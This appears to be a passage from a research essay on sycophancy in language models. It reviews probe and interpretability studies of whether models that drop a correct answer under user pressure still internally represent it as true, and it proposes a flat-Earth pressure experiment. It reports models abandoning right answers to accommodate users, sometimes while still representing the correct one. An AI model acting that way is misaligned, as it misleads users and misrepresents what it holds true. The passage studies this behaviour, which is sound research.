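Researchers could assess the instability claim more easily if they measured a belief-like state when a model reversed its stated position. If the model still represented its old answer as true, it would be accommodating the user, but if the state changed along with the answer, the model might have changed its mind.

Tran (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *Not One Belief*. Tran trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its first answer to a trivia question was right, then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the model's next answer, after the user had repeated the question, agreed or proposed another answer. If the probe measured truth, its score should have risen only when a right answer replaced a wrong one. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. Tran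 concludes that the score is associated with keeping an answer rather than with the answer's truth. This result had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

Tran also had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether its own answers were true. When a user talked it out of a right answer and into a wrong one, the probability it gave to "true" fell by 0.85 on average. One explanation is accommodation, in which the model adopts the user's answer without treating it as true. However, the probability is an output and not a direct measurement of an internal state, and the result comes from one model and one set of questions.

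Other evidence on the mechanism is mixed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study that traced such reversals to late layers of the network, which overrode a correct answer represented in earlier layers. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that the components behind deference to users also help models revise their answers in response to new information generally. Both findings may be right, because reversals can have different causes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes one model that worked out the answer again under pressure and corrected itself, and another that changed its answer without recalculating.

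A fuller experiment could use one of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, in which a user presses a model to agree that the Earth is flat. The probe would need to have already met the four standards, including in role-play and in conversations where the model was told to defer. Before each reply, researchers would read the state for "the Earth is round" and for related claims, such as that a departing ship's hull disappears before its mast. They would also read the state for unrelated facts, to check that the probe still worked.

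Suppose the model agrees that the Earth is flat. If the readings for a round Earth, the ship and the unrelated facts all stayed the same, that would be good evidence of a stable state behind the reversal. If the readings for the Earth and the ship both changed while those for unrelated facts did not, the model would seem to have revised a connected set of representations. If the readings for the Earth and the ship varied independently from run to run, there would be little reason to attribute a stable belief.

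The researchers could then restore the earlier activations to see whether the original answer returns. They could also ask the model to plan a flight around the world and check which shape of the Earth it uses to plan the route. They would also need a comparison case in which a change of answer is reasonable, such as when the traveller's coach has a new timetable.
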